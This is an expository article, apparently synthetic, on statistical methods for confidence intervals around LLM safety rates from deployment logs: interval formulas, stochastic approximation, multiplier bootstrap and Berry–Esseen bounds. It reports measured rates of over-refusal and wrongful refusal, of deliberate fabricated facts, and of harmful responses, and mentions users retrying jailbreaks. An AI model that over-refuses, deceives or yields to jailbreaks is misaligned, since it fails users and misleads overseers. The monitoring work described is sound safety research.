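# Confidence intervals for safety rates updated from deployment logs: the multiplier bootstrap and Berry–Esseen bounds

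## What a safety rate is and what a confidence interval for it claims

A safety rate is the share of a language model's responses that have some safety-relevant property, such as giving harmful help or refusing to answer. Developers estimate these rates on test prompts before release and on people's conversations with the model after release. An estimate from deployment usually rests on a sample, so it has some error. The developer can express that error as a confidence interval, which is a range around the estimate built by a method with a known reliability. If labelled responses arrive in a stream, the developer can update the estimate and its interval with each one, without storing the conversations. Two results from mathematical statistics help the developer judge how far to trust such an interval. Berry–Esseen bounds limit how much the distribution of an estimate can differ from a normal,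 bell-shaped curve at a given sample size. The multiplier bootstrap measures the sampling error of an estimate by running many randomly reweighted copies of it. Both are useful only once the developer has decided exactly which number the interval should contain.

### Which responses, and divided by what

The rate p has no definite value until the developer fixes the population of responses, the unit that counts as one observation, the period, and the rule for labelling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) specify all of these for ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their population is traffic from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, excluding temporary chats, employee and enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. The unit is the final assistant turn of a sampled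 conversation. For GPT-5.4, the period ran from 12 to 26 March 2026 and supplied about 700,000 conversations. The labels came from a judge, another language model that applied written definitions. A definition can be narrower than the label's name suggests. For example, "fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model presents as true although its own reasoning marks them as untrue, so an honest mistake scores zero.

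Measured this way, GPT-5.4 produced 4.6 cases of extremism, 110.2 of disallowed sexual content and 322.3 of fabricated facts per 100,000 assistant turns. A company that uses the same model through the API cannot take these figures as its own rates, because the population did not include its traffic.

The choice of unit alone can change a rate several-fold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a week but 0.01% of messages, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users but 0.03% of messages. The user rates are higher because one such message is enough to count a user, while all of that user's ordinary messages add to the denominator of the message rate. These rates describe what users wrote, not how the model behaved, but the same arithmetic applies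 to both.

Rates that people often mention together can also have different denominators. A harm rate and a refusal rate both divide by all responses in the population, while a wrongful-refusal rate divides refusals of benign requests by benign requests only. Suppose that 950,000 of 1,000,000 requests are benign, and that the model refuses 20,000 requests, 3,800 of them wrongly. The refusal rate is 2% and the wrongful-refusal rate is 0.4%, though 19% of the refusals are wrongful. If the model also gives 1,000 harmful responses, all to the 50,000 requests that were not benign, its harm rate is 0.1% over all responses but 2% over responses to those 50,000 requests.

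Most pre-release figures have the narrower denominators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% (± 0.73%) on the API without a system prompt, as a share of deliberately harmful prompts. The over-refusal rate, 0.34% (± 0.06%) on the claude.ai website, is a share of benign prompts, and the multi-turn scores are shares of whole conversations. The harmless response rate implies that about 5.3% of harmful test prompts drew a response that the graders, who were strict by design, counted as facilitating harm. To get a harm rate in deployment, one would have to multiply that 5.3% by the share of real requests that resemble those prompts. If that share were 1%, an invented figure, the product would be about 0.05% of responses.

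### How rare the events are

Some kinds of failure can be roughly ten thousand times as frequent as others, as they were in Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The paper tested whether outsiders could estimate OpenAI's production failure rates from WildChat, a public set of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll sampled roughly 100,000 of these conversations, had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply, and used a judge running on GPT-5 Thinking to label the replies for 19 categories of disallowed content and misalignment. They compared the results with the best available production rates, which were based on at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

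A harm rate of 0.1%, or one response in a thousand, is towards the high end of that range. Only five of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4 had a higher rate.

### From a log to an interval

A log contains prompts, responses, times and account details, but the estimate of one rate uses only a single digit per response. The developer selects a response from the population, gives it to the judge with the definition of the category, and records X, which is 1 if the judge places the response in the category and 0 if not. X therefore includes any mistake by the judge. The estimate p̂ is the mean of X over n responses. For twenty categories, the developer records twenty such digits for each response.

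Zeros and ones have a convenient variance. Since X² equals X, the average of X² is p, and the variance of one digit is p − p², or p(1 − p). If the digits are independent, the mean of n of them has that variance divided by n, and the square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and p. For large n the estimate is approximately normally distributed, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time. This yields the standard normal interval for a proportion:

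p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 labelled responses are harmful, then p̂ = 0.1%. The standard error is √(0.001 × 0.999/1,000,000), or 0.0032 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.094% to 0.106%, which is 1,000 ± 62 harmful responses. With 200,000 responses and the same rate, the interval would be wider, from 0.086% to 0.114%.

This formula is called the Wald interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to 300 positive cases in 2,000 texts, a share of 15% with an interval from 13.4% to 16.6%. A smaller denominator makes the estimate less precise. If a classifier finds 264 of those 300 positives, its hit rate is 88% with n = 300, and the interval runs from 84.3% to 91.7%. A wrongful-refusal rate is similarly imprecise when few of the labelled requests are benign.

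Published safety rates often use a variant, the Wilson interval, which contains every value of p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error computed at that p. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied it to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief from the assistant in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The normal formula gives nearly the same range, as it does in the million-response example, where the two methods differ by about 0.0002 percentage points. The difference becomes noticeable when the count of events is very small.

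### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. Coverage is the probability that the interval contains its target, the quantity it is meant to contain, over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a fresh million responses, fresh labels and a new interval. The nominal level, written 1 − δ, is the coverage the method is designed to have, so δ = 0.05 for a 95% interval. Actual coverage can be lower when the assumptions behind the formula fail. The particular interval from 0.094% to 0.106% either contains p or doesn't, and the developer does not know which. The calculation does not justify saying that p has a 95% chance of lying in that interval, because a probability statement about p would need a prior distribution over possible rates, as in Bayesian statistics.

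Suppose the million labelled responses are all the responses the model gave in a month. Then the share of harmful responses that month is exactly 0.1% by the judge's labels, with no sampling error. A confidence interval still makes sense for a different quantity, such as the model's underlying tendency to produce harm on this kind of traffic, of which the month is one realisation. If the million are instead a random sample from a much larger number of responses that month, the interval can be for the month's own share.

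Benchmarks raise the same problem. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. Intervals for the population accuracy are wider because they also account for variation in which questions end up in the set. In NIST's analysis, some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the fixed set but not on the broader population.

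The formula also accounts only for sampling error. The interval estimates the share of conversations that the classifier would flag, and the true frequency of harm could be well above 0.052% even if the interval is correct. Sharma and colleagues consider their 0.048% probably a lower bound, because someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never return to the chat to report it.

A confidence interval for one population also doesn't apply to another. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations has a sampling error of about ±20% of the rate. Sheahan and Carroll's predictions of production rates from WildChat were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Some of that error comes from much rarer categories, where chance has a larger effect, but for common failures the difference between old public chats and current traffic probably matters far more than the sample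 size. Errors were by far the largest in the six categories most closely tied to tool use and multi-step tasks, which WildChat hardly contains.

### Independent, identical, stationary

The standard error above assumes that the digits are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one comes from the same distribution and none affects the others.

Independence fails when one person retries the same jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) forty times. If it works once, it will probably work again, so forty ones in the stream from that person give much less information than forty independent ones. Williams and colleagues label only one turn per conversation, which removes the dependence between turns of the same conversation, but labels from different conversations may still be dependent because the same user may have several.

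Labels are "identically distributed" if each has the same chance of being positive before anyone looks at the conversation's topic. The risk can still vary by topic. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. A developer who draws conversations at random from the whole week still gets identically distributed labels, because every draw comes from the same mix of topics. The condition fails if the developer reads the log in order of time, and programmers dominate the working day while personal questions arrive at night, because the chance of a positive label is then higher at night.

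A stream is stationary when its statistical properties do not change over time. This is a weaker condition than i.i.d. because the observations can still be dependent. For example, if about as many users retry jailbreaks every evening, harmful responses arrive in clumps, but the pattern stays the same from week to week. A new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or a jailbreak that spreads on social media breaks stationarity. Suppose the harm rate is 0.05% for the first half of the million responses and 0.15% for the second half. The estimate is again 0.1%, and the formula again gives an interval of 0.094% to 0.106%. That interval is good for the average since launch, but it excludes the current rate of 0.15%. Production rates do drift like this, sometimes by more within the life of one model than between one model and the next.

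### Why a developer would update as it goes

Sharma and colleagues estimate that 0.076% of conversations have severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality, so a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Human reviewers cannot read 100 million conversations a day. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, mentions this difficulty. One workshop participant called the measurement of uncertainty in monitoring "underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

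Privacy is another reason to keep a running estimate instead of the conversations. These include health problems, family quarrels and employers' secrets, and participants in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could review system logs without intruding on users. Sheahan and Carroll released only aggregate rates and kept the production conversations private. A developer that labels each response on arrival and keeps only the running estimate has far less to protect, but it cannot relabel old responses when the definition of harm changes.

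Updating the rate from deployment logs also gives early warning of changes. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the production rate of hateful content in Williams and colleagues' data rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 turns. In the running example, a comparable doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would show quickly. Among 100,000 responses, the developer would expect 100 harmful ones at the old rate, with a standard error of 10, but would see about 200. At a million responses a month, collecting that many takes three days, whereas a monthly report might not show the change for weeks. However, checking the interval every day gives it more chances to miss its target than the nominal 5% allows for.

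When the safety rate is just the share of i.i.d. responses that are harmful, the developer can recompute the normal interval at any time from two integers, the number of responses and the number of harmful ones. These counts are not enough to estimate, say, coefficients that relate harm to topic, language and length of conversation. Without a stored log, the developer cannot refit those coefficients and has to correct them a little after each response.

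## How stochastic approximation updates an estimate with each response

Stochastic approximation finds an unknown value by correcting the current estimate a little after each noisy observation. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, devised it for experiments in which a researcher sets a level, such as the dose of a drug, and sees an outcome that varies by chance. The average outcome rises with the level, and the researcher wants the level at which it equals a chosen number m. If θ_(k−1) is the current level and Y_k is the outcome there, the next level is

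θ_k = θ_(k−1) − α_k(Y_k − m)

An outcome above m lowers the level, and an outcome below m raises it. The researcher fixes the step sizes α_k in advance. If the steps never shrink, random variation in the outcomes keeps moving the level, though such steps are useful when the rate changes during deployment. If they shrink too fast, the level can stall before it reaches the solution. Among other conditions, Robbins and Monro required the sum of the steps to be infinite and the sum of their squares to be finite. Their standard example, α_k = 1/k, meets both conditions.

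### The running proportion as a special case

To estimate a harm rate p this way, treat the current estimate as the level. Let X_k be 1 if response k is harmful and 0 if not, let the outcome be θ_(k−1) − X_k, and set m to zero. The average outcome at any value θ is θ − p, which is zero only at p. The rule becomes

θ_k = θ_(k−1) − α_k(θ_(k−1) − X_k)

Suppose that the first five labels are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, that the starting guess is 0.5, and that α_k = 1/k.

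| k | X_k | Step α_k | Old estimate | Correction | New estimate | Harmful share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0/1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.5 | −0.167 | 0.333 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.333 | −0.083 | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0.4 | 2/5 |

The last two columns agree at every step because, with α_k = 1/k, the rule rearranges to θ_k = ((k − 1)θ_(k−1) + X_k)/k, where (k − 1)θ_(k−1) is the number of harmful responses among the first k − 1. The first step has size 1, so it replaces the starting guess with X_1.

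### Why longer steps and an average

The schedule 1/k suits the plain proportion because the average correction, θ − p, changes one for one with θ. In other problems it can be far too slow. Take the earlier example in which 50,000 of 1,000,000 requests are not benign and draw all 1,000 harmful responses, so that the harm rate on those requests is 2%. Let B_k be 1 for a request that is not benign and 0 for a benign one. The rule

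θ_k = θ_(k−1) − α_k(B_kθ_(k−1) − B_kX_k)

leaves the estimate alone after a benign request and corrects it after any other. Averaged over all requests, the correction is 0.05(θ − 0.02), so its slope is 0.05 instead of 1. At step k the expected error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.05α_k. With α_k = 1/k, about 49% of the error in the starting guess is still there after a million responses.

Steps of 20/k would fix this, but a developer would need to know the slope to choose 20. Huang (2021) explains in the lecture slides *Acceleration of Stochastic Approximation by Averaging* that the best schedule of the 1/k type depends on the slope at the solution, which is usually unknown. Longer steps avoid the problem. With α_k = 1/(2√k), the starting error in the example shrinks to about e^(−50) of its original size over the million responses.

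Longer steps make the estimate noisier, because each new label moves it further. For the plain harm rate of 0.1%, the last estimate after a million responses with these steps has a standard deviation of about 0.05 percentage points. That is half the rate and about 16 times the standard error of the simple proportion.

Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990 proposed taking the long steps and then averaging all the successive estimates. Statisticians call the result the Polyak–Ruppert average, θ̄_n:

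θ̄_n = (θ_0 + θ_1 + … + θ_(n−1))/n

For the five labels above, steps of 1/(2√k) give estimates of 0.25, 0.515, 0.366, 0.275 and 0.437. The mean of these and the starting guess is 0.391, close to the true share of 0.4. A developer can update this mean without storing past estimates by moving it 1/(n + 1) of the way towards each new estimate.

One line of algebra shows why averaging removes the noise. The update rule for the plain proportion rearranges to

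θ_(k−1) = X_k + (θ_(k−1) − θ_k)/α_k

Averaging both sides over k gives the averaged estimate on the left and, on the right, the ordinary mean of the labels plus a remainder built from differences between successive estimates. Most of these differences cancel, so for a long stream the averaged estimate nearly equals the proportion a developer would get by counting.

### The linear case and its limit theorem

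In both rules so far, the correction is a number times the current estimate, minus another number. Linear stochastic approximation extends this to a vector θ of several unknowns:

θ_k = θ_(k−1) − α_k(A_kθ_(k−1) − b_k)

The developer computes the square matrix A_k and the vector b_k from observation k alone. Their population averages are Ā and b̄. The target is the root θ*, which solves Āθ* = b̄ and so makes the average correction zero. For the plain rate, A_k = 1, b_k = X_k and θ* = p. For the rate on requests that are not benign, A_k = B_k and b_k = B_kX_k, so θ* = 0.001/0.05, or 2%.

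Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992 that the averaged estimate is asymptotically normal. In the notation of Butyrin, Moulines and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian approximation for Polyak–Ruppert averaged linear stochastic approximation*, as n grows,

√n(θ̄_n − θ*) → N(0, Σ_∞), with Σ_∞ = Ā⁻¹Σ_εĀ⁻ᵀ

Here Σ_ε is the covariance matrix of ε_k = A_kθ* − b_k, the correction that observation k would still produce if the estimate were exactly right. This correction is pure noise with mean zero. The factors Ā⁻¹ on the left and its transpose Ā⁻ᵀ on the right convert noise in the equation into error in the solution, because an error in b̄ moves the solution by Ā⁻¹ times that error.

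For the plain rate, Ā = 1 and ε_k = p − X_k, so Σ_∞ reduces to p(1 − p), the variance used in the standard normal interval. For the rate on requests that are not benign, Σ_ε is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.00098. Dividing by 0.05² gives Σ_∞ = 0.392 and a standard error of 0.063 percentage points. The usual formula gives the same standard error for 50,000 responses at a rate of 2%, so the theorem needs no separate correction for the smaller denominator.

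The long steps do not make the estimate less precise in the limit, since the step sizes do not appear in Σ_∞, but the conditions still restrict them. Butyrin and colleagues use α_k = c₀(k + k₀)^(−γ), where the offset k₀ makes the first few steps smaller and the step exponent γ is at least 1/2 and less than 1. They exclude γ = 1, the 1/k schedule, because it needs its own analysis. They allow γ = 1/2, although it violates Robbins and Monro's condition on the squares of the steps. The observations must be i.i.d., with A_k and ε_k within fixed bounds. The eigenvalues of Ā must have positive real parts, so that the average correction moves the estimate towards the root, and the noise must vary in every direction.

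### What a finite sample adds

The limit theorem does not give the error for any particular n. Part of that error is in the shape of the distribution, which Berry–Esseen bounds control, and part is in its variance. The variance depends on how much weight each label gets in the averaged estimate. Label X_ℓ shifts the estimate by α_ℓ times its value, and later corrections gradually shrink that shift. Summing the shift over all the estimates in the average gives the label's weight, Q_ℓ, which is close to 1 for most labels. Labels near the end of the stream have less weight because the average stops before they have had their full effect. With n = 10,000 and α_k = 1/(2√k), the label 200 places from the end has about 63% of full weight. These slightly uneven weights raise the variance.

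In the general case the weights are matrices, and the finite-sample covariance is

Σ_n = (1/n)(Q_1Σ_εQ_1ᵀ + … + Q_(n−1)Σ_εQ_(n−1)ᵀ)

Butyrin and colleagues show that

Σ_n = Σ_∞ + n^(γ−1)L + smaller terms,

where the matrix L solves c₀(ĀL + LĀᵀ) = Σ_∞. For the plain rate, Ā = 1 and this equation is 2c₀L = Σ_∞. The variance of the averaged estimate then exceeds its limit by a fraction n^(γ−1)/(2c₀). The largest c₀ that their conditions allow in this case is 1/2, which makes the fraction simply n^(γ−1):

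| Step exponent γ | Excess variance at n = 10,000 | Excess variance at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2/3 | 4.6% | 1% |
| 3/4 | 10% | 3.2% |

The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so an interval based on Σ_∞ is too narrow by about half these percentages. At a million responses, even γ = 3/4 changes the interval only from 1,000 ± 62 harmful responses to about 1,000 ± 63. A small step constant has a larger effect. With c₀ = 0.05, the excess at n = 10,000 and γ = 1/2 is roughly 10% instead of 1%.

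When the rate is low, the starting guess can matter more than any of this. With γ = 1/2 and c₀ = 1/2, it biases the average by about 3.1(θ_0 − p)/n. A guess of 50% for a true rate of 0.1% adds about 0.016 percentage points at n = 10,000, which is half a standard error. At a million responses, the bias is a twentieth of a standard error. A developer can avoid most of it by starting from the previous model's rate, or can leave the early estimates out of the average. In *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Linear Stochastic Approximation*, Samsonov, Moulines and colleagues (2024) run the recursion over 2n observations and average only the second half. This practically eliminates the effect of the starting guess, but the variance is then about that of n observations instead of 2n, so a much shorter warm-up is better for a rate from a long log.

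### When two counters are enough

To estimate a plain proportion, a developer should just count, because counting needs no starting guess or step size and adds no excess variance. The same is true of the rate on a subset of requests, which needs its own two counters.

Counting starts to become awkward with regression. Suppose that 60% of responses come by day, with a harm rate of 0.05%, and 40% at night, with a rate of 0.175%, so that the overall rate is 0.1%. Let N_k be 1 at night and 0 by day, and model the harm rate as θ₁ + θ₂N_k. Least squares fits this model with the vector φ_k = (1, N_k), the matrix A_k = φ_kφ_kᵀ and the vector b_k = φ_kX_k. A harmless response by day lowers only θ₁, while a harmful one at night raises both coefficients, because a single response cannot show whether the estimate of the daytime rate or of the night-time increase was too low. The root is θ₁ = 0.05% and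 θ₂ = 0.125 percentage points. From Σ_∞, the standard error of θ₂ after a million responses is 0.0072 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.111 to 0.139 points.

Four counters would be enough for day and night. In any linear problem, the developer can replace the recursion with running totals of the A_k and the b_k, and solve for the root whenever an estimate is due. Least squares needs 230 distinct totals for 20 coefficients, but about 50 million for 10,000 coefficients, say for words in the prompt. With 10,000 coefficients, the recursion keeps only 20,000 numbers, the current estimate and the average of each coefficient.

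A second use is to estimate the expected number of harmful responses in a conversation from the present turn onwards, which depends on the state the conversation has reached. Suppose that each turn is either ordinary or escalated. An ordinary turn is never harmful. It leads to another ordinary turn with probability 78% and to an escalated one with probability 2%; otherwise the conversation ends. An escalated turn is harmful with probability 2% and leads to another escalated turn with probability 75%; otherwise the conversation ends. The expected number of harmful responses is then 0.02/0.25 = 0.08 starting from an escalated turn and 0.02 × 0.08/0.22, or about 0.007, starting from an ordinary one.

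Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, estimates such values from pairs of successive turns. After each pair, it moves the value of the first turn towards the harm in that turn plus the current estimate for the next one. For example, the current estimates might be 0.005 for ordinary turns and 0.05 for escalated ones. If a harmless ordinary turn then leads to an escalated one, a step size of 0.01 raises the ordinary value to 0.00545. The developer does not have to wait for the conversation to finish or keep its earlier turns. If the vectors φ_k and φ′_k describe the two turns and r_k is the harm score of the first, this is linear stochastic approximation with A_k = φ_k(φ_k − φ′_k)ᵀ and b_k = φ_kr_k. When the conversation ends after the first turn, φ′_k is zero.

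*Statistical Inference for Policy Evaluation with Temporal Difference Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives confidence regions for the coefficients of such a value function, assuming independent samples. Samples read turn by turn from a log are not independent, because successive pairs from one chat share a turn. Drawing one pair at random from each conversation would come closer to independence. The covariance is also harder to obtain than the variance of a proportion, which the developer can find by putting the estimate into p(1 − p). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* treats the unknown covariance matrix as the main obstacle to such intervals, and the multiplier bootstrap is one way around it.

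Robbins and Monro's own example, estimating a quantile from yes-or-no outcomes alone, suggests a third use. Suppose a judge gives each response a severity score, and the developer wants the threshold that only 0.1% of responses exceed. A score above the current threshold raises it by 0.999 times the step, and any other score lowers it by 0.001 times the step. These changes balance on average when 0.1% of responses score above the threshold. When the scores are continuous, no fixed set of counters gives this threshold exactly. The average correction is also a nonlinear function of the threshold, so the linear theory no longer applies directly.

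### Logistic regression and flat curvature

The linear model for harm has a defect: it can predict a negative rate, and when harm is rare it easily does. Logistic regression keeps every prediction between 0 and 1 by modelling the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), as a linear function of the covariates. If p̂_k is the rate it currently predicts for response k, the update is

θ_k = θ_(k−1) − α_k(p̂_k − X_k)φ_k

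This is stochastic gradient descent, where each correction uses the slope of a loss function at a single observation. The recursion is hard to replace here because a short list of totals can't summarize the log unless the covariates take only a few combinations of values. The limiting covariance still has the form Σ_∞ = G⁻¹Σ_εG⁻ᵀ, where G is the curvature matrix of the average loss at its minimum and Σ_ε is now the covariance of the gradient noise there.

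The theorems that bound the error at a given n need stronger assumptions. *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Sheshukova, Samsonov and colleagues, 2025) assumes strong convexity, meaning that the curvature of the average loss stays above some fixed positive number at every θ. Logistic loss doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its curvature falls towards zero as the predicted rate q approaches 0 or 1. In a model with only an intercept, the curvature is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at a predicted rate of 50% and about 0.001 at 0.1%.

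Three papers offer partial solutions. *Adaptivity of averaged stochastic gradient descent to local strong convexity* (2013) shows that, with suitable step sizes, the averaged estimate benefits from the curvature at the minimum even if the developer does not know that curvature. *Statistical inference using SGD* (2017) adds a constant to the loss and squares the result, which leaves the minimum in place and restores the growth condition that its theorem needs. *Optimal non-asymptotic bound of the Ruppert-Polyak averaging without strong convexity* (2017) includes online logistic regression among its examples, but it bounds the size of the error, which is not enough to determine how close the error's distribution is to normal.

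For rare harms, the small curvature at the minimum slows convergence. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the curvature is about 0.001, so corrections near the solution are a thousand times weaker than in the recursion for the plain proportion. With α_k = 1/(2√k), about 37% of a small initial error in the log-odds would remain after a million responses. Steps four times as large would reduce this to about 2%.

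## How fast the averaged estimate becomes normally distributed

Berry–Esseen bounds supply what the limit theorem for the averaged estimate lacks, an upper limit on the error at a particular n.

### The theorem for a simple mean

Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved the original result independently in the early 1940s. Take n i.i.d. observations with mean μ, standard deviation σ and third absolute moment ρ = E|X − μ|³, and let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. Then for every x,

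|P(√n(X̄ − μ)/σ ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C × ρ/(σ³√n)

The largest value of the left side over all x is the Kolmogorov distance between the two distributions. The constant C is the same for every distribution of X, so the distribution affects the bound only through the ratio ρ/σ³. *Improved Berry-Esseen bounds for multivariate nonlinear statistics in convex distance* (Cai, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites a more general inequality by Chen and Shao that reduces to this theorem with C = 6.1. Specialised proofs have since brought C below 0.5.

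For a label that is positive half the time, the ratio is exactly 1, so with 10,000 labels the bound is 0.061 for C = 6.1 and 0.005 for C = 0.5. The true distance is 0.004. The cumulative distribution of the count jumps by 0.8% at exactly 5,000 positives, and the smooth normal curve differs from it by half of that jump. Since the jump shrinks like 1/√n, no general bound can shrink faster. The ratio grows as the event becomes rarer, so the bound is much weaker for rare harms than for this example.

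Suppose the Kolmogorov distance is 0.01. A two-sided 95% interval with the correct standard error contains its target when the scaled error lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The probability of this is the difference between two values of the distribution function, each of which can be off by 0.01, so the coverage lies between 93% and 97%. A one-sided 95% limit involves only one value, so its coverage lies between 94% and 96%. *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov, 2026) points out that when the variance is known, the Kolmogorov distance is exactly the largest coverage error of such one-sided intervals over all nominal levels.

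The same Kolmogorov distance of 0.01 is far more serious at high confidence levels, because it is an absolute difference in probability. A 99.9% interval should miss its target one time in a thousand, but at that distance it might miss 21 times.

### Several coefficients and the convex distance

A confidence region for several regression coefficients is a set in several dimensions. The convex distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same convex set. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.) Ellipsoids and boxes are convex, and so is the slab of values for which an interval for one coefficient covers its target. The convex distance therefore limits the coverage error of all these regions.

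The sets must be restricted, because the distance over all sets would be 1 for every n. A proportion from n labels can only take the values 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, and a normal variable equals one of these values with probability zero.

In one dimension the convex sets are the intervals and half-lines, so the convex distance is at least the Kolmogorov distance and at most twice it. If the convex distance is 0.01, the coverage of a two-sided 95% interval is between 94% and 96%.

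### Splitting the error into a sum and a remainder

The classical theorem applies to sums of independent terms. The averaged estimate is usually not such a sum, because each correction depends on the current estimate, which depends on all earlier observations. The standard proof therefore splits the scaled error T = √n(θ̄_n − θ*) into W + D, where W is a sum of independent mean-zero terms and D is the remainder.

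For linear stochastic approximation the split is exact. With the weights Q_k and the noise ε_k from the previous section,

W = −(1/√n) × the sum of Q_kε_k

D = −(1/√n) × the sum of Q_k(A_k − Ā)(θ_(k−1) − θ*) + the effect of the starting guess

For the plain harm rate, A_k is always 1, so D contains only the starting guess. For the harm rate on non-benign requests, A_k varies randomly between 0 and 1. This variation multiplies the current estimate's error, and the product keeps T from being a simple sum.

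At step k the estimate typically has an error of about √α_k. The terms of D are uncorrelated and have mean zero, so their variances add. The variance of D is therefore of the order of the average step size, n^(−γ), and D is of order n^(−γ/2).

Shao and Zhang proved in 2022 an inequality that turns such a split into a bound. Rescale the problem so that W, the sum of independent terms ξ_1, …, ξ_n in d dimensions, has the identity matrix as its covariance. The convex distance between W + D and a standard normal vector is then at most

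259√d × Σ E‖ξ_k‖³ + 2E[‖W‖‖D‖] + 2Σ E[‖ξ_k‖‖D − D^(k)‖]

where D^(k) is the value D would have if an independent copy replaced observation k. The first term is a Berry–Esseen bound for W alone. The second depends on the size of D. The third is necessary because D and W depend on the same observations. A small remainder could still do damage if it tended to push T over the boundary of a confidence region exactly when W was close to it. If no single observation has much influence on D, this cannot happen often.

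The constant 259 makes the inequality nearly useless for computing an actual error. Even in the most favourable case, the first term is 259d²/√n. For two coefficients and a million responses, that is 1.04, which exceeds the largest possible difference between two probabilities, 1. Cai and colleagues cite an explicit constant by Raič for sums with no remainder, which gives about 0.19 in the same case. They also extend Raič's slower growth with dimension, d^(1/4) instead of √d, to statistics with a remainder, but they don't specify the constant.

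### From n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2)

Three successive proofs for i.i.d. observations differ in how they treat W and D. All three measure the distance to the normal distribution with the limiting covariance Σ_∞.

Samsonov and colleagues gave every observation the same weight in W, so the covariance of W matched Σ_∞ exactly, but the remainder D was larger. As in the rearrangement that explained why averaging works, the first and last estimates do not cancel, and they enter D divided by the step size and by √n. An estimate with an error of √α_n thus contributes 1/√(nα_n), which is of order n^(−(1−γ)/2). The other part of D is of order n^(−γ/2). Slower-shrinking steps reduce the first part and increase the second. The two are of equal order at γ = 1/2, where the bound is of order n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

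Wu and colleagues improved this to n^(−1/3) for temporal-difference learning. *Improved Central Limit Theorem and Bootstrap Approximations for Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Butyrin, Moulines and colleagues, 2025) obtained the same rate for linear problems in general. Both proofs use the uneven weights Q_k in W. The leftover from the first and last estimates is mostly a weighted sum of the noise, so it can be included in W, which only changes the covariance from Σ_∞ to Σ_n. The proofs then replace the normal distribution with covariance Σ_n by the one with covariance Σ_∞. This adds an error proportional to the difference between the covariances, n^(γ−1), which is the square of the corresponding error in the 2024 proof. The n^(−γ/2) error from D remains, so the best choice of γ becomes 2/3.

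In November 2026, Butyrin and colleagues removed the n^(−γ/2) term as well. The Shao–Zhang inequality counts D at its full size, as if D shifted the whole distribution. But in the linear case, the random part of D has mean zero and is uncorrelated with W, so it changes the variance of T by only about its own variance, n^(−γ), which is no larger than n^(−1/2) when γ ≥ 1/2.

To turn this idea into a proof, Butyrin and colleagues first condition on the earliest √n observations, after which all steps are small. They then expand the error in successive orders, each with one more factor of the form A_k − Ā, and keep sixteen of them. The remainder is at most of order n^(−3/2). They treat the retained terms as one function of the remaining observations, rather than separating them into W and D, and apply a different normal-approximation theorem, by Fang and Röllin. The theorem requires that changing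 one observation moves the function by at most a multiple of 1/√n, and that, for each observation, the joint effects of changing it together with each other observation add up to a bounded total. Both conditions hold because each observation's effect on the recursion gradually fades.

| Result | Setting | Error with Σ_∞, up to constants and logarithms | Best γ | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsonov and colleagues, 2024 | Linear | n^(−(1−γ)/2) + n^(−γ/2) | 1/2 | n^(−1/4) |
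| Butyrin and colleagues, 2025 | Linear | n^(γ−1) + n^(−γ/2) | 2/3 | n^(−1/3) |
| Butyrin and colleagues, 2026 | Linear | n^(γ−1) | 1/2 | n^(−1/2) |
| Sheshukova and colleagues, 2025 | Nonlinear | n^(γ−1) + n^(1/2−γ) | 3/4 | n^(−1/4) |

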